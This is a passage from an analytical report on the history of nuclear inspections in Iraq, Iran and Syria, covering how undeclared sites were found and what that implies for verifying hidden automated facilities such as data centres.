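According to a United Nations report, the fourth team checked Iraq's new declaration by visiting the workshops that had made separator parts, and found that their possible output matched the amount of equipment Iraq had declared. Equipment accounting had not helped to find Tarmiya, but it helped inspectors judge whether more plants like it existed.

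Iraq still denied any work on a bomb. On 23 and 24 September a team of 45, acting on intelligence, searched two buildings in central Baghdad, one across the street from hotels that inspectors had used for months. They found the programme's records. Iraqi officials took most of the first day's documents away for about six hours and, by their own later account, removed the files on weapons design. The next day the team refused to give up what it had found, and Iraq held the inspectors in a car park until 28 September. A progress report that they had kept described work on an implosion bomb. In October Iraq admitted that it had built a site called Al Atheer partly for this work.

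In February 1992 inspectors followed up a tip about an underground reactor for making plutonium, but found no evidence of nuclear work at the sites they visited.

### What came out in 1995

In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large collection of documents and equipment that it had kept from the inspectors for four years.

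The new material described a "crash programme" that began after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Iraq had planned to make a weapon from the highly enriched fuel in its research reactors, which the IAEA was inspecting. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* estimates that this could have produced one or two bombs, though not before 1991. Iraq also admitted that it had developed centrifuges at Rashdiya in Baghdad, after claiming that the work was limited to a small project at Tuwaitha.

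The 1991 inspectors had more rights than any treaty is likely to give. They found the largest plants within months, but they learned how far the less conspicuous centrifuge work had gone only through the defection.

### From Tuwaitha to the additional protocol

Baker notes that Iraq's near success drove governments to strengthen nuclear inspections. According to an IAEA document, Hans Blix told the UN General Assembly in November 1993 that the agency had to become better at detecting undeclared material and installations. Several provisions of the 1997 additional protocol correspond closely to what had gone wrong in Iraq.

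| Iraq before 1991 | States with an additional protocol |
|---|---|
| Inspectors saw about a quarter of Tuwaitha | The state describes every building on a nuclear site, and inspectors can ask to enter any of them |
| Workshops made separators and centrifuge parts without telling the agency | The state declares where anyone makes such equipment |
| Iraq failed to report some of the uranium it bought and produced | The state reports its uranium mines, its ore-processing plants and large stocks of raw uranium |
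| Inspectors took samples only to check declared material | Inspectors can also take swipes and other samples to look for undeclared work |

These rules would probably have exposed the work at Tuwaitha, because the prototype separators stood on a site that inspectors already visited. It is much less certain that they would have exposed Tarmiya. Iraq had declared nothing there, so inspectors would have needed a reason to choose it. At such a place the rules at first allow them only to take samples, and the plant's chemical buildings had large air filters designed to hold back particles. Inspectors would probably still have needed a tip from a government.

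Iraq could also have refused to sign the protocol, which is voluntary. But other states would have seen a refusal, whereas the gap in the old rules had applied to everyone and attracted little attention. An equivalent rule for automated facilities would require owners to list every hall on a declared campus, and manufacturers to list their factories, from the first day of the agreement.

### The allegations of 2002 and 2003

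By October 1997 the IAEA had carried out more than 1,000 monitoring inspections in Iraq, most of them without notice, according to its *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1997). The inspectors had found no sign of prohibited equipment, material or activities. They left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years.

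On 18 September 2002 the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told Congress that Saddam Hussein's regime "has an active program to acquire and develop nuclear weapons", as DVIDS's *Iraq and Its Quest for Nuclear Weapons* reports. American officials cited Iraq's orders for high-strength aluminium tubes, which they took for centrifuge parts, and reports that it had tried to buy uranium from Niger. They also alleged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

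Inspectors returned in November 2002. In their first two months, the IAEA and UNMOVIC, a new UN commission for the other weapons, made more than 350 inspections and had "unfettered access", according to *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* (Cortright, Millar and colleagues, 2003). On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that its teams had inspected 141 sites, 21 of them for the first time, and had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. They had concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets and that the letters about Niger were forgeries. UNMOVIC visited 411 sites before it withdrew on 18 March, two days before the invasion began. It found some empty chemical warheads and had Iraq start destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but it found no stockpiles.

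The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country with soldiers, captured documents and interviews. It concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq had made no concerted effort to restart it. The group found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991. The only offer it discovered came from a Ugandan businessman in 2001, and the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi turned him down. These findings deserve considerable weight because the group worked for the governments that had made the allegations and had strong reason to report any programme it found. It also reported that senior Iraqis expected Saddam Hussein to resume the work once sanctions ended.

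### Why innocent evidence looked guilty

Iraq's earlier lies had left gaps in the record that nobody could fill. In 1991 it had secretly destroyed and buried equipment. In 1997 it gave the IAEA a 62-page list of equipment that the programme had handed to a military unit to hide. Iraq had since recovered about 70% of the items and shown them to inspectors. An analyst could read the other 30% as remnants of a programme that had ended or as stock for one that was still running.

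Iraqi officials first denied that their intelligence service had helped to buy nuclear equipment. When inspectors produced documents that proved it had, the officials replied that its role had been so small that they had forgotten it. The IAEA noted that Iraq claimed to have abandoned its nuclear programme in April 1991 but had gone on hiding papers and equipment until at least August 1995. This concealment looked like evidence of a continuing programme, but the Iraq Survey Group later explained it as an attempt to hide past violations and keep knowledge for the future.

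The IAEA warned in 1998, in a passage that FAS reproduces, that finding "no indication" of prohibited work was different from establishing its "non-existence", and that it was prudent to assume Iraq had kept documents. That assumption was correct, as the Iraq Survey Group later found two scientists who had kept papers and parts. But others treated missing papers as grounds for suspecting a current programme. Newswise's *How Close Is Iraq to Getting the Bomb* (2002) cites a watchdog group's complaint that Iraq had never surrendered two completed bomb designs. UNMOVIC listed about 100 unresolved disarmament issues. A country would fail to produce its files whether it had destroyed them or was hiding them, so their absence was weak evidence of either.

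Non-nuclear projects also looked suspicious. Before the 2003 invasion, Iraq was planning a magnet production line, buying machines to wind carbon fibre and setting up a department for rotating machinery, all of which could have helped a centrifuge programme. The Iraq Survey Group found that each was for a specific military or commercial product, such as missiles. The former head of bomb design was working on an electromagnetic gun, apparently to shoot down aircraft. Iraq's best engineers had worked on the bomb, so almost any advanced project was likely to employ some of them.

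Defectors' accounts could no longer establish whether Iraq had hidden weapons facilities. The engineer who fled in 1991 gave a correct account, which inspectors could check against the power supply and the discs. A later informant, known as Curveball, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. American officials relied on his account in 2003, but he later admitted inventing the laboratories.

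A clean inspection is stronger evidence that there is no programme when inspectors would have been likely to find one. Before 1991 their chance of finding Tarmiya was close to zero because they never went there, so their good reports from Tuwaitha were almost no evidence about the rest of Iraq. In 2003 they had a much higher chance of finding a revived centrifuge programme, because they could go anywhere and, as the Iraq Survey Group points out, such a programme would have had to build thousands of machines and produce tonnes of uranium gas to feed them.

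Suppose a government is 80% sure a hidden programme exists. If it thinks inspectors would find such a programme nine times out of ten, a search that finds nothing should reduce its confidence to about 29%. If it thinks they would succeed only twice in ten, its confidence should fall only to about 76%. These figures are invented, but they help explain how reasonable people could disagree in 2003. Iraq's history made officials more confident that it had a programme and less confident that inspectors could find it. The estimate of two in ten fitted the inspectors of the 1980s much better than those of 2003.

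Iraq could not easily have disproved the allegations, because it had destroyed its equipment in secret. An agreement on automated facilities should therefore require owners to dismantle undeclared equipment in front of inspectors and keep the records, even when an owner has decided to end a violation and would rather not admit to it.

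## Iran and Syria: how the undeclared sites came to light

After 1991, inspectors in Iraq had rights imposed on a defeated country, but in Iran and Syria they had only ordinary treaty rights. They usually learned where to look from a foreign government or an exile group. The table lists the main sites by when work on them began, where that is known.

| Site | Work began | First known clue | Made public | Inspectors' first access | Start to access | Finding |
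|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavizan-Shian, Iran | 1989 | early 1990s, suspicious orders | May 2003 | June 2004 | 15 years | site razed, no nuclear material in samples |
| Kalaye Electric, Iran | about 1995 | not disclosed | February 2003 | March 2003 | 8 years | secret centrifuge tests |
| Varamin, Iran | 1999 | 2018, seized files | March 2020 | 2020 | 21 years | uranium particles |
| Natanz, Iran | 2001 | by 2002 | August 2002 | February 2003 | 2 years | two unfinished enrichment plants |
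| Dair Alzour, Syria | 2001 | 2001, contacts with North Korea | September 2007 | June 2008 | 7 years | bombed reactor |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 | some years before 2009 | September 2009 | October 2009 | 3 years | unfinished enrichment plant |
| Turquzabad, Iran | 2009 | 2018 | September 2018 | February 2019 | 10 years | uranium particles, containers gone |
| Three sites linked to Dair Alzour | unknown | by 2008 | 2008 | 2024 | at least 16 years | uranium particles at one |
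| Syrian fuel store | unknown | by 2024 | August 2026 | August 2026 | unknown | 73 tonnes of uranium metal |
| Isfahan enrichment plant, Iran | unknown | not disclosed | June 2025 | none by early December 2026 | unknown | location unknown |

For the seven sites with a known starting year, the median delay between the start of work and the first access was eight years. The median delay between disclosure and access was only about half a year. Most of the delay therefore came before anyone outside government knew about the site. These figures exclude sites that nobody has found, so the true delays are probably longer.

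### Natanz, Arak and a workshop in Tehran

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, told reporters in Washington about secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. It described Natanz as a fuel factory. By December, analysts had identified it as a probable centrifuge plant from satellite images of the large halls Iran was building there below ground. American intelligence reportedly knew about Natanz already, so the exiles may have passed on somebody else's discovery.

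When Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA visited Natanz in February 2003, Iran showed him a pilot plant with more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuges in place, and underground halls meant for more than 50,000. But Iran could argue that it had broken no rule by building them, because it had not accepted the modified rule on new plants and the 180-day deadline under the old rule had not yet arrived. Iran accepted the modified rule that month.

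Arak is missing from the table for a similar reason. The exiles had found a plant for making heavy water, which lets some reactors run on natural uranium. Such a plant handles no uranium, and the agency does not count it as a nuclear facility. Iran announced the reactor that would use the heavy water in May 2003, before starting to build it. So on a strict reading, the two most famous "undeclared sites" were not yet undeclared facilities when they became public.

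The clear violation was at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran said that it had made centrifuge parts there but had never used nuclear material. It let inspectors into part of the workshop in March 2003 and the rest in May, but did not allow them to take samples until August, after it had renovated the building. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium that matched nothing Iran had declared.

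In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at the workshop with uranium gas. Inspectors had found 1.9 kilograms of the gas missing from cylinders that Iran had imported in 1991. Iran had blamed leaking valves, but now said it had used the missing gas in the tests.

Some particles in the samples were highly enriched uranium, which suggested that Iran had come much closer to making bomb material than it admitted. Iran said the particles came from second-hand centrifuge parts it had bought abroad. In 2005 the agency compared them with parts from Pakistan and concluded that most of the highly enriched particles had probably come from there. The samples had exposed Iran's earlier account as false, but they did not prove that Iran had made highly enriched uranium.

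### Why a particle is such good evidence

Laboratories pick out single particles from the inspectors' swipes and measure the proportions of uranium isotopes in them. A particle of uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about 6 trillionths of a gram but contains roughly 13 billion uranium atoms. About 0.7% of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, and a higher share means somebody enriched the material. Cleaning or repainting the room does not change the proportion in a particle that remains.

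Uranium decays so slowly that the particles hardly change within a human lifetime. Natural uranium can also be informative, because a particle's shape and chemistry can show that it is *anthropogenic*, meaning it came from chemical processing and not from soil.

The method works at declared plants too. In January 2023 inspectors at Fordow found particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared no production above 60%. Iran attributed them to brief fluctuations in the process, and the agency accepted that explanation.

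### Fordow and the date of the duty to declare

Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency about Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, on 21 September 2009. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that they knew about the plant, and American officials said they had been watching it for years. Iran may have disclosed it because it had learned that the announcement was coming.

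Inspectors who visited in late October found a plant for about 3,000 centrifuges. Construction was at an advanced stage, and no centrifuges had been installed. Iran said work had begun in the second half of 2007, but the agency's satellite images showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006.

The difference mattered legally because Iran had announced in March 2007 that it would go back to the old 180-day rule. If it chose the site for the plant only after that, it could claim that it had declared the plant early. If it had decided in 2006, it had broken the rules even by its own reading. The agency rejected the argument because a state cannot cancel the modified rule by itself. Inspectors of a data centre might also have to prove when somebody decided to build it, which they cannot establish from images of digging.

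Iran again stopped applying the modified rule in February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (4 June 2026) describes Iran as the only state with significant nuclear activities that does not apply the rule.

### Sites that Iran cleared first

Lavizan-Shian in Tehran housed the Physics Research Centre, a military body whose foreign orders had made Western governments suspicious in the early 1990s. Satellite images show the buildings standing in August 2003 and gone by March 2004. Iran, which had also removed soil, explained that it had returned the land to the city after a dispute between the defence ministry and the municipality.

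Inspectors took samples in June 2004 and found no nuclear material, but they warned that the demolition would have made any traces very hard to detect. A better clue came from vacuum equipment that had left the site before then. Inspectors sampled it in 2006 at a Tehran university that had links to the centre, and found particles of highly enriched uranium. The agency later concluded from other information that Iran had drilled a disc of uranium metal at Lavizan-Shian in 2003.

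The clearing of Turquzabad, a warehouse district south of Tehran, was less successful. In January 2018, Israeli agents stole a large archive of nuclear documents from another warehouse in Tehran. That September, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Turquzabad held secret nuclear equipment. Satellite images showed that Iran had removed shipping containers from the site that year. Inspectors arrived in February 2019 and found uranium particles produced by human activity in their samples.

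The agency eventually concluded that the containers at Turquzabad had held nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from the earlier weapons programme. The particles were strong evidence of what had been there, but they did not show where the containers had gone, and the agency could not say.

The longest gap between suspected nuclear work and sampling was about 17 years, at Varamin, where the agency believes Iran processed uranium until 2003. Iran demolished most of the buildings there in 2004. In 2020, it refused access to Varamin and to Marivan, a suspected explosives test site, for months before granting it in August. Samples from both sites contained anthropogenic uranium.

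### A declared plant that inspectors cannot find

On 12 June 2025 the agency's board ruled that Iran had broken its obligations by failing to cooperate over undeclared material at several of these sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States joined on 22 June.

Inspectors have still not seen the plant. It is on the agency's list of 22 declared facilities, but the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), diplomats believe it is in a network of tunnels at Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) reached the same view, though a senior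 diplomat told Reuters that the plant's location remained unknown. Rules for automated facilities should require coordinates with the first notice, because a declaration without a location gives inspectors little more than confirmation that a facility exists.

In February 2026 the agency offered to examine the plant's design documents in Tehran, which would not require entering the tunnels. It had also seen regular vehicle traffic in commercial satellite images of the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles carried, and the agency asked to check the stock. Iran replied that both places had been illegally attacked and that continuing threats made normal inspections impossible.

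On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and all inspections stopped. Inspectors returned on 1 June, but only to the nuclear power station at Bushehr. During the period the June report covers, they had no access to any other declared facility, including ten that the 2025 strikes had not affected, so bomb damage alone does not explain the lack of access.

Little had changed by November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reported that the only inspections of the previous quarter had again been at Bushehr. On 13 November the IAEA urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Six days later four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to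 let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

Iran's ambassador replied that this blamed the victim for the attacker's actions, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. Iran also objected to an American offer of rewards for nuclear information. Such rewards may bring in witnesses, but in this case they have given Iran another reason to keep inspectors out.

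The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. It does not know how much remains or where it is. It has also been unable to visit Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it cannot estimate how many centrifuges Iran could install at a new site. Resuming inspections would not recover the production figures missing since then.

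### A reactor behind false walls

Syria's reactor stood in a canyon near the Euphrates, at a site called Dair Alzour in the agency's reports and Al Kibar elsewhere. North Korean engineers had helped to build it, and it closely resembled their country's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. After finishing the main hall, the builders added thin outer walls and a light roof that changed its outline to a plain box. An earth bank blocked the view from the bottom of the canyon.

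They hid the services as well. The reactor needed no cooling tower because pipes would carry water from the river to an underground tank. The high-voltage equipment was also underground. In the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), an intelligence official said that the finished building had no external features that would identify it as a reactor.

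In 2001, American intelligence learned of contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrians, and by 2003 it judged that they were probably working on something nuclear. In 2005 it received indications of a joint project in the Dair Alzour region. Analysts searched images of the region only after that, and noticed a large unidentified building. Archived images helped little because the sharp ones were taken after the building's exterior was complete.

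Photographs taken inside the Syrian building confirmed that it housed a reactor. According to *The Destruction of Al Kibar* (Oleson, 2019), Israeli agents entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, head of Syria's atomic energy commission, in early March 2007 and copied his computer, which held almost three dozen photographs. Analysts compared windows, doors and a ventilation duct in such photographs with satellite images and established that they showed the same building. The photographs also showed the reactor's steel liner and the pattern of tubes in its top, which matched the reactor at Yongbyon.

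Syria had tried hard to limit what any insider could reveal. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) quotes a former director at a Syrian research centre, who said that staff went to the site for single technical tasks and were told nothing outside their own field. Motorcycle couriers reportedly carried sensitive messages on paper. These precautions did little to protect the project once a senior official kept pictures of it on a computer abroad.

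### Why Israel bombed it before any inspection

Israel and the United States agreed on what the building was but not on what to do about it. According to Al Majalla, President George W. Bush preferred to expose the project and apply diplomatic pressure, while Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, thought this would not be enough. Israeli intelligence believed the reactor might start within about two months. Bombing it once it was running could have spread radioactive material. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel.

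Neither government had told the IAEA. Six months passed between the theft of the photographs and the attack, which was enough time to request a special inspection, but a request would have warned Syria. Israel also had reason to expect delay, given how North Korea had responded to such a request in 1993. Nobody requested an inspection, so it is impossible to know how Syria would have responded.

The silence after the attack is harder to defend. Syria covered the ruins with tarpaulins, removed equipment, blew up what was left on 10 October and had buried the remains by the end of the month. The United States did not inform the IAEA until April 2008. American officials explained that publicity might have pushed Syria to retaliate. That is a serious reason, but they could have told the agency in confidence. In 2011 the agency regretted that Israel had used force "before the Agency was given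 an opportunity to establish the facts".

### What the inspectors found in 2008

On 2 May 2008, the IAEA asked to visit Dair Alzour and three other places that some governments had linked to it. Syria agreed only to the Dair Alzour visit. Inspectors arrived on 23 June, 52 days after the request and more than nine months after the bombing. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008) reports that satellite images of the other three sites showed landscaping and the removal of large containers shortly after the request.

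Samples from the bombed site contained anthropogenic natural uranium, which was hard to reconcile with Syria's claim that the building had been a missile facility. Syria suggested that the uranium had come from Israeli bombs, and pointed out that one sample had three particles while four others taken within 30 metres had none. But particles are not spread evenly, so four clean samples do not invalidate a positive one. The agency considered the bombs an unlikely source because of the particles' shape and distribution. Israel denied that its munitions were the source.

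The graphite and stainless steel in the samples were weaker evidence. This type of reactor uses large amounts of graphite, but the grains were too small to test for purity. The stainless steel was suitable for nuclear work but also for many other uses.

The cooling system was more informative. The agency calculated that the pumps could remove 25 megawatts of heat, as much as a reactor of this size would produce. Removing that much heat would take about 600 litres of river water a second if the water warmed by 10 degrees. A missile building would have no use for such a cooling system. Syria said that the pumps supplied a water treatment plant five kilometres away, but satellite images showed that the two were not connected until after the bombing.

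Purchasing records also suggested a reactor. Syria's atomic energy commission had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that improves concrete as a radiation shield. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. The commission cancelled the rest of the order after the reactor was destroyed. These records do not prove what the barite was for, but Syria's explanation is less convincing because the shipping papers gave a different one.

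The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. The agency's board found Syria in breach of its obligations that June and reported it to the UN Security Council.

Sampling also led Syria to change its account of a small declared research reactor near Damascus. In 2008 and 2009, inspectors found uranium particles there that did not match Syria's declared stock. Syria first said the particles came from reference materials or a transport container. When further samples contradicted this, it admitted to unreported experiments with tens of grams of a uranium compound. The agency accepted that explanation in 2011 after visiting the plant at Homs that the uranium had come from.

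### What Syria has opened since 2024

Bashar al-Assad's government finally let inspectors into the three related sites in 2024, before rebels overthrew it that December. Arms Control Today (2025) reported that samples from one site contained processed natural uranium, some of it consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide. The new government agreed in June 2025 to give the agency unrestricted access.

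The largest discovery was at a site the agency had not known about until Syria reported it on 17 July 2026. Inspectors who went there in August found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods. The agency established that Syria had made the fuel itself, in an undeclared plant. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026), one of the three related sites was meant for "planned reprocessing activities", which would have extracted plutonium from the spent fuel.

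Syria's new leaders had apparently not found the store on their own. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Israel had been watching "Site 99" for two years and had bombed its entrances soon after Assad fell. When American officials raised the site, the Syrians said they did not know it held nuclear material. An American official said the contents included yellowcake, a uranium powder, which the IAEA would remove. The IAEA, however, reported metal, which Syria says it will keep. If this was the same site, foreign intelligence agencies had the right place but an incomplete idea of what was there.

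At Dair Alzour, excavators uncovered the cooling system. Zappei (2026) reported in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* that inspectors who saw it on 29 August confirmed it was consistent with a reactor's. The inspectors had found nothing at two other locations and were waiting for sample results. Murphy (2026) reported in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* that on 9 September the board declared Syria no longer in breach.

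That was 25 years after construction began and 19 after the bombing. The agency's 2011 assessment was right about the reactor, but finding the fuel took a change of government. A verifying body that identifies one hidden automated factory should ask which other sites supplied it.

### Syria's chemical sites

Syria failed to declare far more chemical sites than nuclear ones. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its stockpile, but had to amend the declaration repeatedly. Around the start of 2015, OPCW samples from a military research centre contained traces linked to sarin and VX, nerve agents that Syria had not declared there.

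Since Assad's fall, the OPCW has estimated that more than 100 places beyond the declared ones may have had a role in the programme. The estimate covers sites that inspectors have reason to check, and some will turn out to be innocent or empty. The new authorities have begun to correct the declaration and are helping the OPCW dispose of what remains. Inspectors worked in Syria for years under the old government while all these possible sites stayed off the declaration, so a declared list can be incomplete even after years of inspection.

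### What an automated site would leave behind

No search for an automated facility has tested which traces survive, so this comparison is by analogy. An enriched uranium particle is direct evidence of the process that inspectors are looking for, and computers and robots leave nothing like it. Dust from a data centre contains copper, plastic and aluminium, as dust from an office does, and a robot factory sheds the same oil and metal as an ordinary workshop. Even a perfect chemical trace of a server would not show what it had computed or whether anybody had been in charge.

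The best physical parallel for a data centre is the cooling system at Dair Alzour, which was still recognisable after 19 years underground. The pipes of a big water-cooled data centre might last as long, but an air-cooled hall might leave only its power connections.

Equipment can carry evidence away from a site, as the university's vacuum pumps did from Lavizan-Shian. Inspectors could use serial numbers to trace chips faster than the agency traced the particles at Kalaye Electric, where it needed two years and Pakistan's help to link them to foreign parts, but they would first have to obtain the chips. If the containers removed from Turquzabad had held servers, inspectors would have found nothing in samples from the empty yard.

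Inspectors therefore have to rely more on records and witnesses. The missing uranium gas and the barite papers both exposed inconsistent accounts, and unexplained chips or cooling units could do the same. Interior photographs would be at least as valuable as they were in Syria, particularly if they showed serial numbers. A single picture of an empty control room would prove much less, since the operator may have stepped out briefly. Only dated pictures taken over several weeks would suggest that the room is normally empty.

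Late access is also a bigger problem at automated sites than at nuclear ones. Inspectors were still able to find uranium at Varamin 17 years after the work had stopped, but the owner of an automated site could remove servers and delete logs within days. In Iran and Syria, inspectors typically got access half a year after disclosure, which could be long enough for an owner to destroy most of the evidence at an automated site. A government that finds such a site should therefore give the verifying body its images, shipping records and witness statements before announcing the discovery, and the body should have a request for access ready when the owner first hears of the discovery.
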